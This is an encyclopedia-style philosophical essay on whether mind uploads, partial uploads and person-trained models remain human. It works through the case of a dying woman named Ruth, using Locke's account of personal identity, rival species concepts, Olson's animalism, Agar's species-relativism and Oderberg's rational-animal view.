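# Whether uploads and human-derived digital minds remain members of humanity

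## What uploads are and what "human" can mean

Mind uploading, or whole brain emulation, is a proposed way of copying a particular person's brain into software that would think and act as that person does. Nobody has yet done it with a human brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) traces the idea to the physicist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined synthetic parts replacing brain cells one by one. Science fiction writers took it up, and philosophers have since used it to test theories of what a mind is and what it takes for someone to survive. It also raises the question of whether the software would still be human, and on what grounds anyone could say so.

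Suppose Ruth, who is seventy, is dying. With her consent, a laboratory preserves her brain at death, scans it, and builds software from the scan. Her body is gone. When technicians start the software, it reports waking up. It remembers Ruth's childhood and wedding, asks after her daughter by name, and believes it is Ruth.

### How an upload would be made

An upload is software that reproduces the workings of one particular person's brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would. In Sandberg and Bostrom's outline, a laboratory scans the brain's structure, turns the scan into a software model, and runs the model on suitable hardware. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes human-scale work as still at the proof-of-concept stage and adds an earlier step. Researchers would first record the brain's activity while the person is alive, because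 a wiring diagram alone does not reveal how strongly or how often each cell fires. The mapping comes after death and destroys the tissue. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, image each slice, and use software to trace the cells and their connections.

On Sandberg and Bostrom's account, the builders of an upload need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. The behaviour of the whole should follow, so the builders would not need to understand how memory or consciousness arises. This works only if details below some level make no difference to how the brain functions. Experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford mostly guessed that this level lies somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the chemistry inside cells.

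The model also needs a body, which could be a simulated one in a virtual world or a robot. People deprived of sensation and movement develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within days, and an emulated brain would probably do the same. A scan that stopped at the neck would miss any motor control Ruth's spinal cord had learned, so her upload might spend subjective months unable to move its new body properly. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that this would threaten her identity, since people with spinal injuries do not lose theirs.

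An emulation differs from a good imitation in its internal workings, and Sandberg and Bostrom define the difference formally. Suppose a system has a state *x*(*t*) that changes under inputs *I* by a rule *f*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), and produces outputs *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A second system, with its own rule *F*, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if *F* is also the same rule as *f* under a one-to-one matching of the two systems' states. Brains are probably too chaotic for an emulation to meet this definition strictly, because tiny initial differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore allow an emulation to drift from the original, as long as it stays within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise.

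### Hybrids, partial uploads and person-trained models

A mind could also be uploaded gradually, without scanning a dead brain. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) describes a procedure in which a tiny device attaches itself to a neuron, learns to reproduce its behaviour, replaces it and moves on to the next. If Ruth had begun this while healthy, she would for a time have been a hybrid, a living human being with some brain functions running on digital hardware. Chalmers calls people in this condition "partial uploads", but that name better fits an emulation of only part of a person's brain or psychology. If the scan of Ruth's brain had missed the regions that held her memories of the last twenty years, the resulting software would be a partial upload in this sense and, unlike the hybrid, would have no living body.

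A person-trained model is built without copying a brain. A company might train a language model on Ruth's letters, recordings and answers to interview questions until it talks as she did. Zanichelli and colleagues class such a model as a simulation, and they use the example of a diary to explain why. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Recording more of a life helps less than one might hope. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a lifetime's recordings would hold under 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, while a brain has at least 10¹⁴ connection strengths scattered over a grid of 10²² possible connections. Chalmers is more hopeful. He thinks a superintelligent AI might rebuild something close to a working duplicate from records, especially if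 they included detailed brain images. The result would be nearer to an upload than to a chatbot.

"Human-derived digital mind" covers uploads, partial uploads and person-trained models. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) defines digital minds by traits an observer can check, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn, and leaves open whether they experience anything. Likewise, calling software made from Ruth a digital mind does not imply that it experiences anything.

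### Three senses of "human"

A biologist, a metaphysician and a human-rights lawyer could all be asked whether Ruth's upload is human and answer different questions.

In the biological sense, a human is an organism of the species *Homo sapiens*. *Animal Cognition and Moral Status* (2022) uses the word this way and keeps "person" for beings whose features give them moral standing. An embryo and a patient who will never regain consciousness are both human in this sense. Ruth's upload is not human in this sense, because it has no cells or metabolism.

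The metaphysical sense concerns human nature, meaning whatever makes a being the kind of thing that humans are. Reason is an old and popular candidate. A newborn cannot reason, but one can still hold that it belongs to a rational kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* attributes this view of infants and people with severe cognitive impairments to the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Whether the upload has a human nature depends on what that nature includes. If reason is enough, the upload may qualify, but so may a reasoning Martian, and calling the Martian human sounds wrong. If human nature includes an animal body, the upload does not qualify.

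In the moral and political sense, a human is a member of the community that human rights protect. Membership in that community has never depended on biology alone. Slave-owning societies gave enslaved people fewer legal rights than free people, although both were *Homo sapiens*. Philosophers disagree about what should qualify a being for membership. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two accounts. On Elizabeth Anderson's, a being can belong to human society without being human. Warren Quinn's distinguishes "rights of respect", for which the capacity to will is enough, from "rights of humanity", which come from belonging with other human beings. On Quinn's account, Ruth's upload could have a claim to the rights of respect and still need a separate argument for the rights of humanity.

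### The same human being and the same person

In a chapter added to *An essay concerning human understanding* in 1694, Locke drew a distinction that closely fits Ruth's case. He argued that what makes something the same thing over time depends on what kind of thing one is asking about. An oak remains the same oak as its matter changes because one life continues throughout. A human being (Locke's word is "man", by which he means the living animal) also lasts through one continued life in one organised body. A person, by contrast, is "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and can think of itself as the same self at different times. Sameness of consciousness makes it the same person, and Locke allows that this consciousness might pass from one substance to another.

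Locke defends the distinction with two stories. The first is a travellers' report of a parrot in Brazil that answered questions sensibly. If all parrots talked like that, Locke says, people would count them as rational animals but not as men, whereas a creature of human shape with no more reason than a cat would still be a man. In the second, a prince's soul, carrying the memory of his past life, enters a cobbler's body. Locke says everyone would see that the result is the same person as the prince and answers for what the prince did, but nobody would call him the same man.

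Ruth's upload is like Locke's prince, except that her mind has no other human body to move into. On Locke's terms, the upload might be the same person as Ruth, but it cannot be the same human being, because Ruth's biological life ended and no other human life continued it. A hybrid is harder to classify, because Locke says that the same man requires the same body "not shifted all at once", which leaves some room for gradual replacement.

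Locke called "person" a forensic term, used to decide who owns an action and deserves the praise or blame for it. If the upload is Ruth in this sense, it must, among other things, keep her promises. But Locke admitted that he could not rule out that one thinking thing might seem to remember another's deeds as its own, and he relied on God's goodness to prevent so serious an error. Scanning comes with no such guarantee, so the upload that remembers the wedding may be Ruth, or it may be a new thinker with a false memory of getting married.

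### Descent, continuity and derivation

Arguments that an upload belongs to humanity often appeal to its origin, which can mean several relations. One is biological descent, which occurs through reproduction, as from Ruth to her daughter. Another is psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of memories, intentions, beliefs and character, like the one linking Ruth at seventy to Ruth at twenty. A weaker relation is informational derivation, which something has if it was built from data about a person, whether or not any of that person's psychology continues in it.

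| | Biological descent | Psychological continuity with Ruth | Informational derivation from Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's daughter | Yes | No | No |
| Ruth as a hybrid | Yes, from her own parents | Yes | Only in the digital parts |
| Ruth's upload | No | Yes, if the copy is faithful and has a mind | Yes |
| A partial upload of Ruth | No | In part, on the same conditions | Yes |
| A model trained on Ruth's letters | No | Doubtful | Yes |

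The upload can thus have much of Ruth in it without being anyone's biological offspring, while her daughter is her biological descendant but has none of her memories. Someone who says that uploads are human "because they come from us" has to specify which relation makes them human, since informational derivation alone would also count the model trained on letters as human.

### Moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Full moral status is the degree people ordinarily ascribe to adult humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the core of this status as a presumption against interference so strong that it forbids killing one such being to save several others. Some philosophers add strong reasons to aid the being and treat it fairly. If Ruth's upload has full moral status, deleting it to free up disk space would be comparable to killing someone.

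Philosophers disagree about what moral status rests on. Many base it on a being's own capacities, such as self-awareness, the ability to set ends or the ability to care. Kind-based accounts instead base it on the kind of being an individual is, whatever that individual can do. These accounts are attractive because they protect newborns and adults with severe cognitive impairments, whom the more demanding capacity tests exclude. Critics reply that it is arbitrary to give an individual high status for capacities that only other members of its group have.

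Uploads reverse this dispute because they may have the relevant capacities without belonging to the species. In *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, Clarke and Savulescu (2021) list uploaded minds among the cases that call for fresh thought, and point out that making species membership *necessary* for moral status would exclude artificial beings, however sophisticated. Most philosophers who appeal to species treat membership as sufficient but not necessary. On that view, showing that Ruth's upload is not *Homo sapiens* removes one possible ground for its moral status but leaves open the others.

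"Is it human?", "is it the same person?" and "does it matter morally?" are therefore different questions, and their answers can vary independently. A stranger is human and matters morally but is not Ruth. If Locke's parrot really could reason, it would have a good claim to matter morally without being human. If Ruth's body had survived in a permanent coma, it would have been a human organism, but people would have disagreed about its moral status. Chalmers separates identity from consciousness with the example of a molecule-for-molecule twin, who would have the same conscious states as he does. If he were killed and the twin spared, he would still have died. Sandberg and Bostrom make similar distinctions in their list of success criteria for emulation. An emulation might pass for Ruth among her friends, be conscious as she was, or continue her as the same person, and Sandberg and Bostrom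 say it is not obvious how these achievements are related.

### Whether software could be conscious

Much depends on whether an upload would be conscious. Chalmers divides the field into biological theorists, who hold that only living systems can be conscious, and functionalists, who hold that the right causal organisation is enough in any material. He sides with the functionalists and argues from gradual replacement. If silicon parts that work exactly like neurons replaced Ruth's neurons one at a time, her consciousness would vanish suddenly, fade, or stay. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single tiny part would have ended it. If it faded, she would be badly wrong about her own experience while behaving and talking just as before. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that her consciousness would stay.

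A committed biological theorist can accept one of the odd outcomes, or deny that replacement parts could ever work exactly like neurons. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) rejects the starting point. It treats consciousness as fundamental and tied to a living substrate, which makes uploading incoherent, like trying to move a landscape by copying the map. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) proposes a probability of at least 50 per cent that Emma, an imagined emulation, is conscious and has moral interests. It also says that, on current evidence, it would be unreasonable to put the probability that her interests are comparable to an ordinary human's below 1 per cent. Some philosophers would give consciousness less weight. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that the capacity to be reasonable and rational tells us more about the standing an AI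 system should have than minimal sentience does.

None of this settles whether uploads are members of humanity. Even if the functionalists are right and Ruth's upload thinks, feels and cares what happens to it, someone who believes that only living organisms of the human species are human will still say that the upload is not human.

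## The view that only living organisms of the species are human

On this view, Ruth's upload is not human, however well it remembers the wedding. The argument is that humans are animals of the species *Homo sapiens*, every animal is a living organism, and the upload is not a living organism.

This argument is appealing partly because it assumes so little. It sets no test of intelligence or memory and can leave open whether the upload is conscious. But it depends on the word "species", whose meaning is disputed. Biologists have offered more than twenty definitions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*, and philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a species is. If a respectable account of species included the upload, the argument would be seriously weakened.

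### Interbreeding populations

The most familiar definition of a species, which the biologist Ernst Mayr did much to establish, is a group of organisms that can interbreed and produce fertile offspring. The upload cannot reproduce this way, but neither could Ruth at seventy, and nobody doubts that she was still human. Membership must therefore depend on belonging to a population that interbreeds, whether or not each member can. Biologists already need this allowance to count a ring species as one species, because its populations form a geographic circle in which neighbouring populations can interbreed but distant ones cannot.

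On Mayr's account, the upload is clearly not a member of the human species. Ruth belonged to the human population because she was born into it, and she passed on her genes within it, but the upload did neither. If the laboratory had also kept her genome on file and later used it to make an egg cell, a child who grew from that egg would be Ruth's biological child, and the upload would have contributed nothing.

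The same account defines species by interbreeding, so organisms that reproduce asexually, which are the majority on Earth, belong to no species. A thousand uploads that multiplied by copying would likewise belong neither to our species nor to one of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the exclusion of most organisms a serious drawback, which is a reason to also ask whether an upload would belong to our species under accounts that don't require interbreeding.

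### Branches of the tree of life

Phylogenetic accounts drop this requirement. They define a species by its unique ancestry, as one twig on the tree of life, so when a bacterium splits in two, both halves stay in the species. A defender of the upload could argue that if a microbe can stay in its species through copying, Ruth can too.

The comparison fails because a dividing bacterium makes its offspring out of its own living substance, and the offspring goes on to live and divide, whereas the scanner reads Ruth's dead brain and writes a file. If ancestry means reproduction by living things, the upload has no parent and is not on the human branch. Someone could stretch "ancestry" to cover copying, but HeLa cells, a line of human tumour cells that laboratories have kept growing since 1951, suggest that even literal biological descent from a human being may not be enough to make something human.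 The philosopher David Oderberg rejects ancestry-based definitions of species, but his view does not help the upload much either, since he holds that humans are by nature rational *animals*.

### Species as historical individuals

In the 1970s the biologist Michael Ghiselin took up the more basic question of what a species is. He argued that it is one large historical thing with a beginning, an end and parts, rather than a class of similar things, as copper is. The philosopher Hull (1978) gave the best-known defence of this view in *A Matter of Individuality*.

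Hull starts from the role that species play in evolution. A species evolves when natural selection makes a rare trait common. That happens only if parents pass the trait to their offspring, generation after generation, which requires each generation to be in causal contact with the one before. A species must therefore be continuous in space and time, much as an animal's organs must exist together for the animal to function. Copper, by contrast, can occur anywhere in the universe at any time. On this view, Ruth was a part of *Homo sapiens*, roughly as a cell is part of a body, rather than a member of it in the way a coin is a member of the class of copper objects.

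If that is right, resemblance does not make something human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a species to a family, since a son's best friend may look exactly like him and still not be part of the family. According to *What is an individual*, a post on the philosophy of biology at the blog Evolving Thoughts, humanoids on another planet who were biologically identical to us would still not be *Homo sapiens*. If even biological identity is not enough, an upload does not become human by matching a person's memory and temperament. Abilities do not matter either. An organism can be born without reason, sociability or a moral sense and still be human, because being part of the lineage is both necessary and sufficient.

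Unlike the humanoids, however, the upload has a causal connection with us, since it exists only because of Ruth. But Hull's account requires the *right* causal connection, and his argument suggests that this is the one through which a population inherits traits and evolves. Ruth's upload receives her traits, but it is not the next generation of a population. If uploads began to copy themselves with small variations, and some variants spread at the expense of others, they might form an evolving lineage. By Hull's reasoning, that lineage would presumably be a new historical individual that began in a laboratory, not a part of *Homo sapiens*.

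### Clusters of properties with shared causes

The philosopher Richard Boyd's account of species gives uploads their best chance of counting as human. He agrees that no single property is essential to a species, but he thinks species are natural kinds anyway, because their members share a cluster of properties that have common causes. Someone who knows that Lizzy is a dog can predict with better than chance accuracy that she has four legs, although a three-legged dog is still a dog. Boyd calls the causes homeostatic mechanisms because they keep the cluster fairly stable. They include interbreeding, shared programmes of development and exposure to the same selection pressures.

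Ruth's upload has many of the properties in the human cluster. It speaks, grieves, misremembers and gets bored as people do, and a psychologist who knew only that it came from a human brain could predict much of its behaviour. Olson argues in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that nobody could move into a computer, but even he allows that a person who existed there might be "psychologically human". But the upload has no metabolism, genes, growth or sex, and almost nothing else that a physiologist studies. Boyd's account gives no fixed weights for these properties.

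The causes of the upload's traits give reasons both for and against counting it as human. Human genes, a human childhood and seventy years among other people produced its psychology, and the scan carried the result over. The upload therefore has a causal link to a human being that a robot designed to act like a person lacks. *Transhumanism Doesn't Threaten Homo Sapiens, Just How We Understand Evolution*, a popular article in Inverse that applies Boyd's theory to the human future, describes such robots coming ever closer to the human cluster without quite joining it, because they would never share our ancestry. But Boyd's mechanisms are supposed to *sustain* a cluster, and they no longer act on the upload after the scan. It takes no part in gene flow, no new embryo develops to renew the pattern, and anyone with access to the files could quickly rewrite its temperament.

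How much this matters depends on whether critics are right about a weakness in Boyd's theory. The members of a species, and the mechanisms that act on them, vary between places and periods. The standard view in systematics, the science of classifying living things, is that they are one species because they form one continuous lineage. Boyd counts ancestry among his mechanisms but treats similarity as decisive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this conflicts with how biologists identify species. If the critics are right, the cluster account needs a lineage requirement, which the upload fails. If Boyd is right, the upload must qualify by similarity, and its lack of a living body counts heavily against it. The upload probably belongs to a kind that psychologists would find useful, something like "human-type minds", and falls outside the kind that biologists call *Homo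 sapiens*. This is the only one of the four verdicts that a reasonable person could dispute.

Hybrids are easier to classify on this view, because Ruth would still have had human parents and a living body if she had devices in her head. The Inverse article considers people with implants that do their reasoning for them and concludes that the human cluster would widen to include them if they could still interbreed with everyone else. How to classify someone whose last neuron has been replaced depends on whether a person can survive gradual replacement.

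Other accounts of species do not improve the upload's position much. Most philosophers of biology think that relations such as ancestry define a species, but Devitt (2018), in *Historical Biological Essentialism*, argues that a species' essence is partly historical and partly intrinsic. He objects that relations leave part of the question unanswered. If Ruth is human because she can interbreed with other humans, we still need to know what makes them human. Devitt's account is harder for the upload to satisfy, because it would need both the right history and the inner properties that cause typical human traits. Unless the brain's organisation alone is enough, the upload's chips are the wrong inner properties. John Dupré is more permissive, and accepts ways of sorting organisms into species that serve purposes outside biology, such as cooking. Perhaps psychologists could then have a species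 that includes Ruth's upload. But that would only be a fact about how psychologists use the word, which has its biological sense in the short argument.

### Why a human organism cannot move into a computer

A caterpillar and a butterfly belong to one species, even though they look less alike than Ruth and her upload sound. A single organism is first the caterpillar and then the butterfly, so the upload could be a late stage of a human life in the same way only if something were first Ruth and then the upload. If there were such a thing, and it did not stop being human along the way, the upload would be human because Ruth was, and no separate argument would be needed to show that it belongs to the species.

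Animalism rules this out. It is the view that each of us is a living human organism and lasts only as long as that organism does. *Another Argument for Animalism* expresses it as a claim about each individual:

∃*x* (*x* is an animal and *x* = you)

Animalists hold that you are identical to an animal, meaning a biological organism of the primate species *Homo sapiens*. They are not saying that you *have* a body that is an animal, or that you live inside one.

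Olson, a leading animalist, begins his case by noting that when you look in a mirror, you see an animal. It is exactly your size, has your weight, temperature and anatomy, and behaves just as you do. The obvious conclusion, he argues, is that you are that animal. Animalists often add that the animal has a healthy human brain and so presumably thinks. If you were something other than the animal, there would be two thinkers in your chair with the same thoughts, and you could hardly tell which one you were.

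Scanning an animal may leave it unharmed, injure it, kill it or scatter its atoms, but in none of these cases does the organism turn into information and travel to the computer. If animalism is true, Ruth was once a microscopic embryo of a few dozen cells, and the machine never was. So whatever woke up in the computer after she died and technicians sliced her brain was not Ruth.

Olson thinks the obstacle applies to material things in general, so his main argument does not depend on animalism. He says that we are material things, and that a material thing can replace all its matter bit by bit, as our bodies do, but cannot survive losing all of it at once. In ordinary uploading, no matter passes from the person to the computer, so he concludes that people cannot travel that way, any more than a stone, a shoe or a dog can travel by telegraph.

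To show what happens without this principle, Olson imagines two societies that each hold a scan of Wittgenstein's brain from shortly before his death. The British society wants a replica to answer questions about his work, because it would rather not subject the man himself to the interrogation. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein back, to attract foreign visitors. If uploading moves people, both plans should be possible. Yet both societies would do the same thing, which is run the same data on a computer, so there would be no difference between the man and a copy of him. Running the scan on two machines raises a related difficulty, because one man cannot be two. Olson attributes both puzzles to a more basic problem, which is that no part of Wittgenstein would have moved anywhere.

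### Replies from patterns, statues and stages

A defender of uploading can deny that we are material things. Transhumanists, who hope to use technology to escape the limits of human biology, often say that a person is a pattern. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compares himself to the shape that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. A pattern can travel by telegraph. But a pattern that can exist in two places is something like the text of *Moby-Dick*, which all its copies share, and Olson objects that such things never really change. When someone moves chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs take on a different pattern, but the square pattern itself does not become round. Ruth slept, woke and changed her mind, so she was not a pattern. She may have been an *instance* of one, but so is every concrete object, including every organism, and being an instance of a pattern is not enough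 to let a thing move into a computer.

Another reply compares a person to a clay statue. The statue and the lump of clay share all their matter, but the statue can outlast the lump if a sculptor replaces an arm. Ruth may likewise have shared her matter with an organism and could continue without that organism, made of computer parts instead. Olson answers that this asserts what needed explaining, because anyone who finds it absurd that a material thing could be sent down a telephone line will find it just as absurd after the comparison with statues.

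Olson takes more seriously the view that things have stages in time as well as parts in space, and that any collection of stages, however scattered, makes up an object. On this view, one object consists of Ruth up to her death and the upload afterwards. Another consists of Ruth up to her death and her neighbour afterwards, but nobody would call it a person or take comfort in its survival. The view therefore needs a way to tell which collections are people, and Olson finds it plausible that a person's stages must have a self-interested reason to care about one another.

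Olson tests uploads against this by imagining that kidnappers scan him without harming him, make a computer person from the scan, and let him choose which of the two they will torture. If he cared only about himself, he says, he would pick the computer person without a qualm. If uploading preserved what matters to him, he should be indifferent. The story fits Ruth's case imperfectly, because Olson's body would survive the scan and hers did not. Some people will feel that concern for the upload makes more sense when the original is dead. Olson replies that such concern should not depend on who else exists, but he admits he is not very confident about this part of his case. The argument from material continuity is stronger.

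### The reply from brain transplants

The classic objection to animalism imagines a brain transplant. Suppose surgeons had moved Ruth's living brain into a healthy body that had lost its own, and the patient woke up, remembered Ruth's childhood and asked for Ruth's daughter by name. Most people would say that Ruth had a new body. But the old organism would still be on the operating table with an empty skull, and machines might even keep it alive. If Ruth went with her brain and the organism stayed behind, she was never the organism, and animalism is false.

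Animalists can insist that Ruth is still on the table, and that the patient is a different human being who has received her brain, as someone else might have received her kidney. They can add that our intuitions about such operations are unreliable, because in everyday life a person's psychology never leaves the animal. This reply is consistent, but few people who hear the story can believe it, and the objection remains the most serious one animalism faces.

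The transplant story supports the case for uploads less than it first appears to. The surgeons moved Ruth's brain, so the story shows at most that she goes where her brain goes, and a few philosophers do say that we are brains or parts of brains. But as Olson points out, the brain is a physical object like a heart, and scanning leaves it in the laboratory, whole or in slices. To apply the story to uploads, we must also assume that only the information in the brain matters, not the tissue. Sydney Shoemaker made this assumption. He imagined a machine that records everything in one person's brain, erases that brain and writes the record into the blank brain of another body, and he claimed that the person would move with the record. Olson does not know whether any other philosopher has agreed. Uploading also requires a further step, because the record goes into a computer instead of another brain.

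So a person can give up animalism because of transplants and still think that Ruth died. Even someone who accepts every step of the argument can conclude only that Ruth survived. In the biological sense she would be a former human, since she would no longer be an organism of any species.

### Agar on what posthumans would lose

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks that if uploading takes people out of the human species, that can be a reason against it. His book *Humanity's End* makes his full case against radical enhancement, which *Thoughts about our species' future* (Agar, 2010) defines as raising human abilities far beyond anything now possible for human beings. *Book review* (Bronstein, 2010) lists uploading among the technologies that Agar thinks could destroy the human species, along with research to halt ageing and some kinds of inheritable genetic engineering. Agar defines a species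 as a set whose members are normally able to reproduce with one another and want to, and uploads and humans could not reproduce with one another. Transhumanists also hope to enhance the intelligence of uploaded people without limit, so uploading could be the start of the radical enhancement he fears.

His argument rests on what he calls species-relativism, the claim that experiences and ways of living that one species rightly values may have no value for another. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), a blog post on the book, reconstructs the reasoning in five steps:

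1. Humans should do what promotes or honours their values and avoid what does not.
2. What members of one species rightly value may be worthless to members of another.
3. Radical enhancement may produce beings who are not human.
4. It may therefore produce beings whose lives lack value from a human point of view.
5. Humans should therefore not pursue it.

The blog post adds the opening premise to fill a gap in Agar's summary. Getting from "may" to "should not" also requires a precautionary principle that rules out a policy if there is even a small chance of a very bad result. The post criticizes this principle as incomplete until someone specifies how bad the result must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what remedy follows.

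*Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (Agar 2014) gives examples of what people would lose by becoming posthuman. Readers love Jane Austen for what she tells them about human beings, and people care about the distinctively human ways in which they relate to their families and friends. These goods depend on roughly human abilities, and a vastly cleverer mind might find them worthless. "There's nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman," Agar writes, and he says the same of being a chimpanzee. But given what he cares about, he thinks it would be a mistake for him to become either one. He argues that changing slowly would still be a mistake, just as people have good reason to avoid dementia even when it comes on gradually.

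Ruth's upload is an awkward case for this argument. A faithful copy of a seventy-year-old woman would have her abilities and no more, and it would enjoy *Emma* as much as she did. By Agar's reproductive definition, it would be outside the species but still have all its human values. It would suffer the losses he describes only if someone later enhanced it. Ruth was also dying. Agar accepts that a person may reasonably risk death to escape a greater risk of it, like someone who jumps from a car heading for a cliff, and he says that this argument gives no grounds for rejecting radical life extension. He has a reason for a healthy person not to become a superintelligence, but it is much less clear that he has a reason for Ruth to refuse the scan.

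Critics have called the argument circular. It holds that humans should stay human because they value human life, but merely being human does not oblige anyone to remain so. The Philosophical Disquisitions post makes a similar point by comparing species-relativism with cultural relativism. If posthuman life has value from a posthuman point of view, humans need a reason not to adopt that point of view. In the book, Agar answers that boundaries between species are more likely to matter morally than boundaries between cultures, but according to the post he still has to show that this one does. The letter suggests a better defence, because there Agar appeals to his own particular attachments. But that defence no longer depends on species membership, since someone who cared about mathematics above all else might lose very little by becoming posthuman.

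Others object that Agar does not clearly define "human". A woman with enough implants and prostheses might do things that no human can do today while having an ordinary human genome, and it is unclear whether she would still belong to the species. Bronstein adds that a test of who can reproduce with whom will be of little use if most conceptions happen in a petri dish, and proposes treating a species as a group that shares in a common act of "social reproduction". Humans and chimpanzees do not form such a group, but Ruth's upload might well belong to ours, since it could help bring up her grandchildren. The definition that best protects Agar's values may therefore include the being he wanted to exclude. The term "radical" is also unclear. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Truly Human Enhancement*, a review of one of Agar's later books, points out that by the standards of the late eighteenth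 century, computers have already enhanced human intellectual powers enormously.

### Outside the species

The biological accounts suggest why few philosophers make species membership a requirement for moral status. On Hull's account, Ruth was human because of her place in a lineage, not because of her reason, feelings or conscience. Having that place is much like being someone's cousin. Relatives may owe one another special help, but nobody thinks they are free to mistreat everyone else. The more firmly an upload is excluded on biological grounds, the less the exclusion seems to bear on how people should treat it.

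Olson's kidnapping story contains the same concession. He grants for the sake of argument that a computer person could feel pain, and he stipulates that the suffering will be just as great whichever victim he chooses. If he is right about identity, he has no selfish reason to care what happens to the one in the computer, but he still has the reason anyone has to care about a stranger being tortured.

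## The view that a rational nature makes a being human

The Aristotelian tradition defines a human being as a rational animal, a definition older than any biologist's. It names a broad class, animals, and the feature that distinguishes humans within it, reason. It concerns "human" in the metaphysical sense, and a newborn counts as rational because it belongs to a rational kind. The definition doesn't mention genes or ancestors, so Ruth's upload could satisfy it without having either, provided that it could reason and that something made of software could be an animal.

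In everyday life the definition and biological taxonomy pick out the same beings, but in other cases they can differ. Oderberg (2014), in *Could There Be A Superhuman Species?*, considers *Homo habilis*, an early hominid that had long arms and a brain less than half the size of ours, and may have made tools much as people do. If it could reason, it was a rational animal and therefore human by the Aristotelian definition, although taxonomists put it in a different species. He thinks its ape-like looks are a poor reason to exclude it. People have been badly wrong before about who is human. In 1906 the Bronx Zoo displayed Ota Benga, an African pygmy, with an orang-utan and a parrot.

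### Form, reason and the talking parrot

Oderberg argues that any superhuman with a body would still be human, against transhumanists who expect technology to produce a new species superior to ours. He distinguishes species by their form, which covers an organism's appearance, its structure and the way it characteristically functions. He thinks genes matter only because they usually go along with these features. On his view, we would have no reason to put Tom and Jerry in one species if the cat and the mouse turned out to be genetically identical, and no good reason to separate two racehorses with the same build and behaviour if they turned out to share hardly any genes. Biologists have divided one freshwater worm into two species because of its DNA, although all the specimens look the same. Oderberg replies that the division matters only if it shows up in what the worms do, such as how well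 they tolerate a toxin.

He rejects defining species by ancestry for a similar reason. Physicists can trace how the chemical elements formed after the Big Bang, but chemists still classify hydrogen by its structure and behaviour. He says it would be circular to reply that species differ from elements because they are historical things, if the only reason for thinking them historical is that ancestry defines them. But Hull also argued that species are historical because only a continuous lineage can evolve by natural selection. The charge of circularity does not apply to that argument, so the case for defining species by form rather than ancestry is weaker than it looks.

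The next step is to say what the human form is. For Oderberg it has two components:

- Reason is the capacity for abstract thought. A rational being can move from particular things to general concepts, combine concepts into judgements, and draw inferences from them. He argues that this requires language and makes possible most of what is distinctive in human life, including plans, morality, humour and politics.
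- Animality is having a living body that carries on nutrition, metabolism, reproduction and self-preservation and keeps its internal conditions stable. An animal also has senses, which it uses to tell what is harmful from what is beneficial.

He claims that reason and animality shape how a creature lives and acts more than anything else does, and that a being with both is enough like us to be one of us, whatever else is true of it.

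Oderberg applies this to Locke's parrot, which Locke thought would be a rational animal but not a man. Leibniz agreed with Locke and added that unless the definition of "man" mentioned the body's shape, spirits would be men too. Oderberg answers that spirits have no bodies, so they are not animals. Of the parrot, he says that a creature that could really reason could no more be a parrot than a cat could be a robot. He admits that he does not argue for this claim, but he does argue that the creature would be a human being that looked like a parrot.

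He applies this view even to Glog, an imaginary alien with three heads full of liquid hydrogen and twelve tentacles around a body of clay. Glog sucks in helium through a glass tube, expels xenon, and reproduces by shaking itself into pools that reassemble as new bodies. It also plans its life, worries, and thinks about its own death. He argues that we could understand Glog despite its unfamiliar body, because the obstacles would be technical. If Glog spoke in microwave pulses, we could build a detector, and if it seemed distressed in a room full of xenon, we could try adding helium. He concludes that Glog is human, and that it differs from us as a Great Dane differs from a chihuahua.

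The argument is weakest where it moves from "like us in what matters most" to "human". Someone who agrees with Locke can accept everything in the story and call Glog a rational alien. Oderberg partly answers this by suggesting that readers who stumble over the word "human" use "rational animal" for a while instead. But then his conclusion is only that rational animals form a single deep kind, which leaves open whether "human" is the name of that kind or of one variety within it. His own test also causes a difficulty, because Glog shares almost none of Ruth's appearance or structure, and it shares her functions only under a description so general that breathing helium through a tube counts as nutrition.

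Oderberg's argument about superhumans follows from a scholastic maxim that a thing's species does not change when it has more or less of some quality. An enhanced person would know more or be stronger, and these are differences of degree. A being that was both superior to us and of another kind would have to reason without being an animal, like an angel, or be God. Agar feared that radical enhancement could take people out of humanity. If Oderberg is right, it could not, and an upload that qualified as human at the start would stay human however clever it became.

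He thinks the classification matters in practice. If engineered superhumans tried to dominate everyone else, the conflict would be a civil war rather than an invasion, and civil wars are usually more bitter. But he accepts that people would feel this only if they recognised the superhumans as their own kind.

### Software, robots and grown bodies

Oderberg considers uploads in a long footnote and does not exclude them, although the word "animal" seems to rule out anything in a computer. He thinks uploading scenarios make enormous assumptions about what is possible and about personal identity, but grants them for the sake of argument. A person who had moved into silicon would still need perceptual organs to supply her mind with data, and a body through which she could sense, feel and act on her decisions. That body, he says, "would have to possess the basic features of any animal body", even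 if it were not made of biological material. He sees no more reason to deny that she would be one of us than to deny it of Glog.

The footnote does not go through the life functions listed in his main text, so readers have to infer what he should say about particular kinds of upload.

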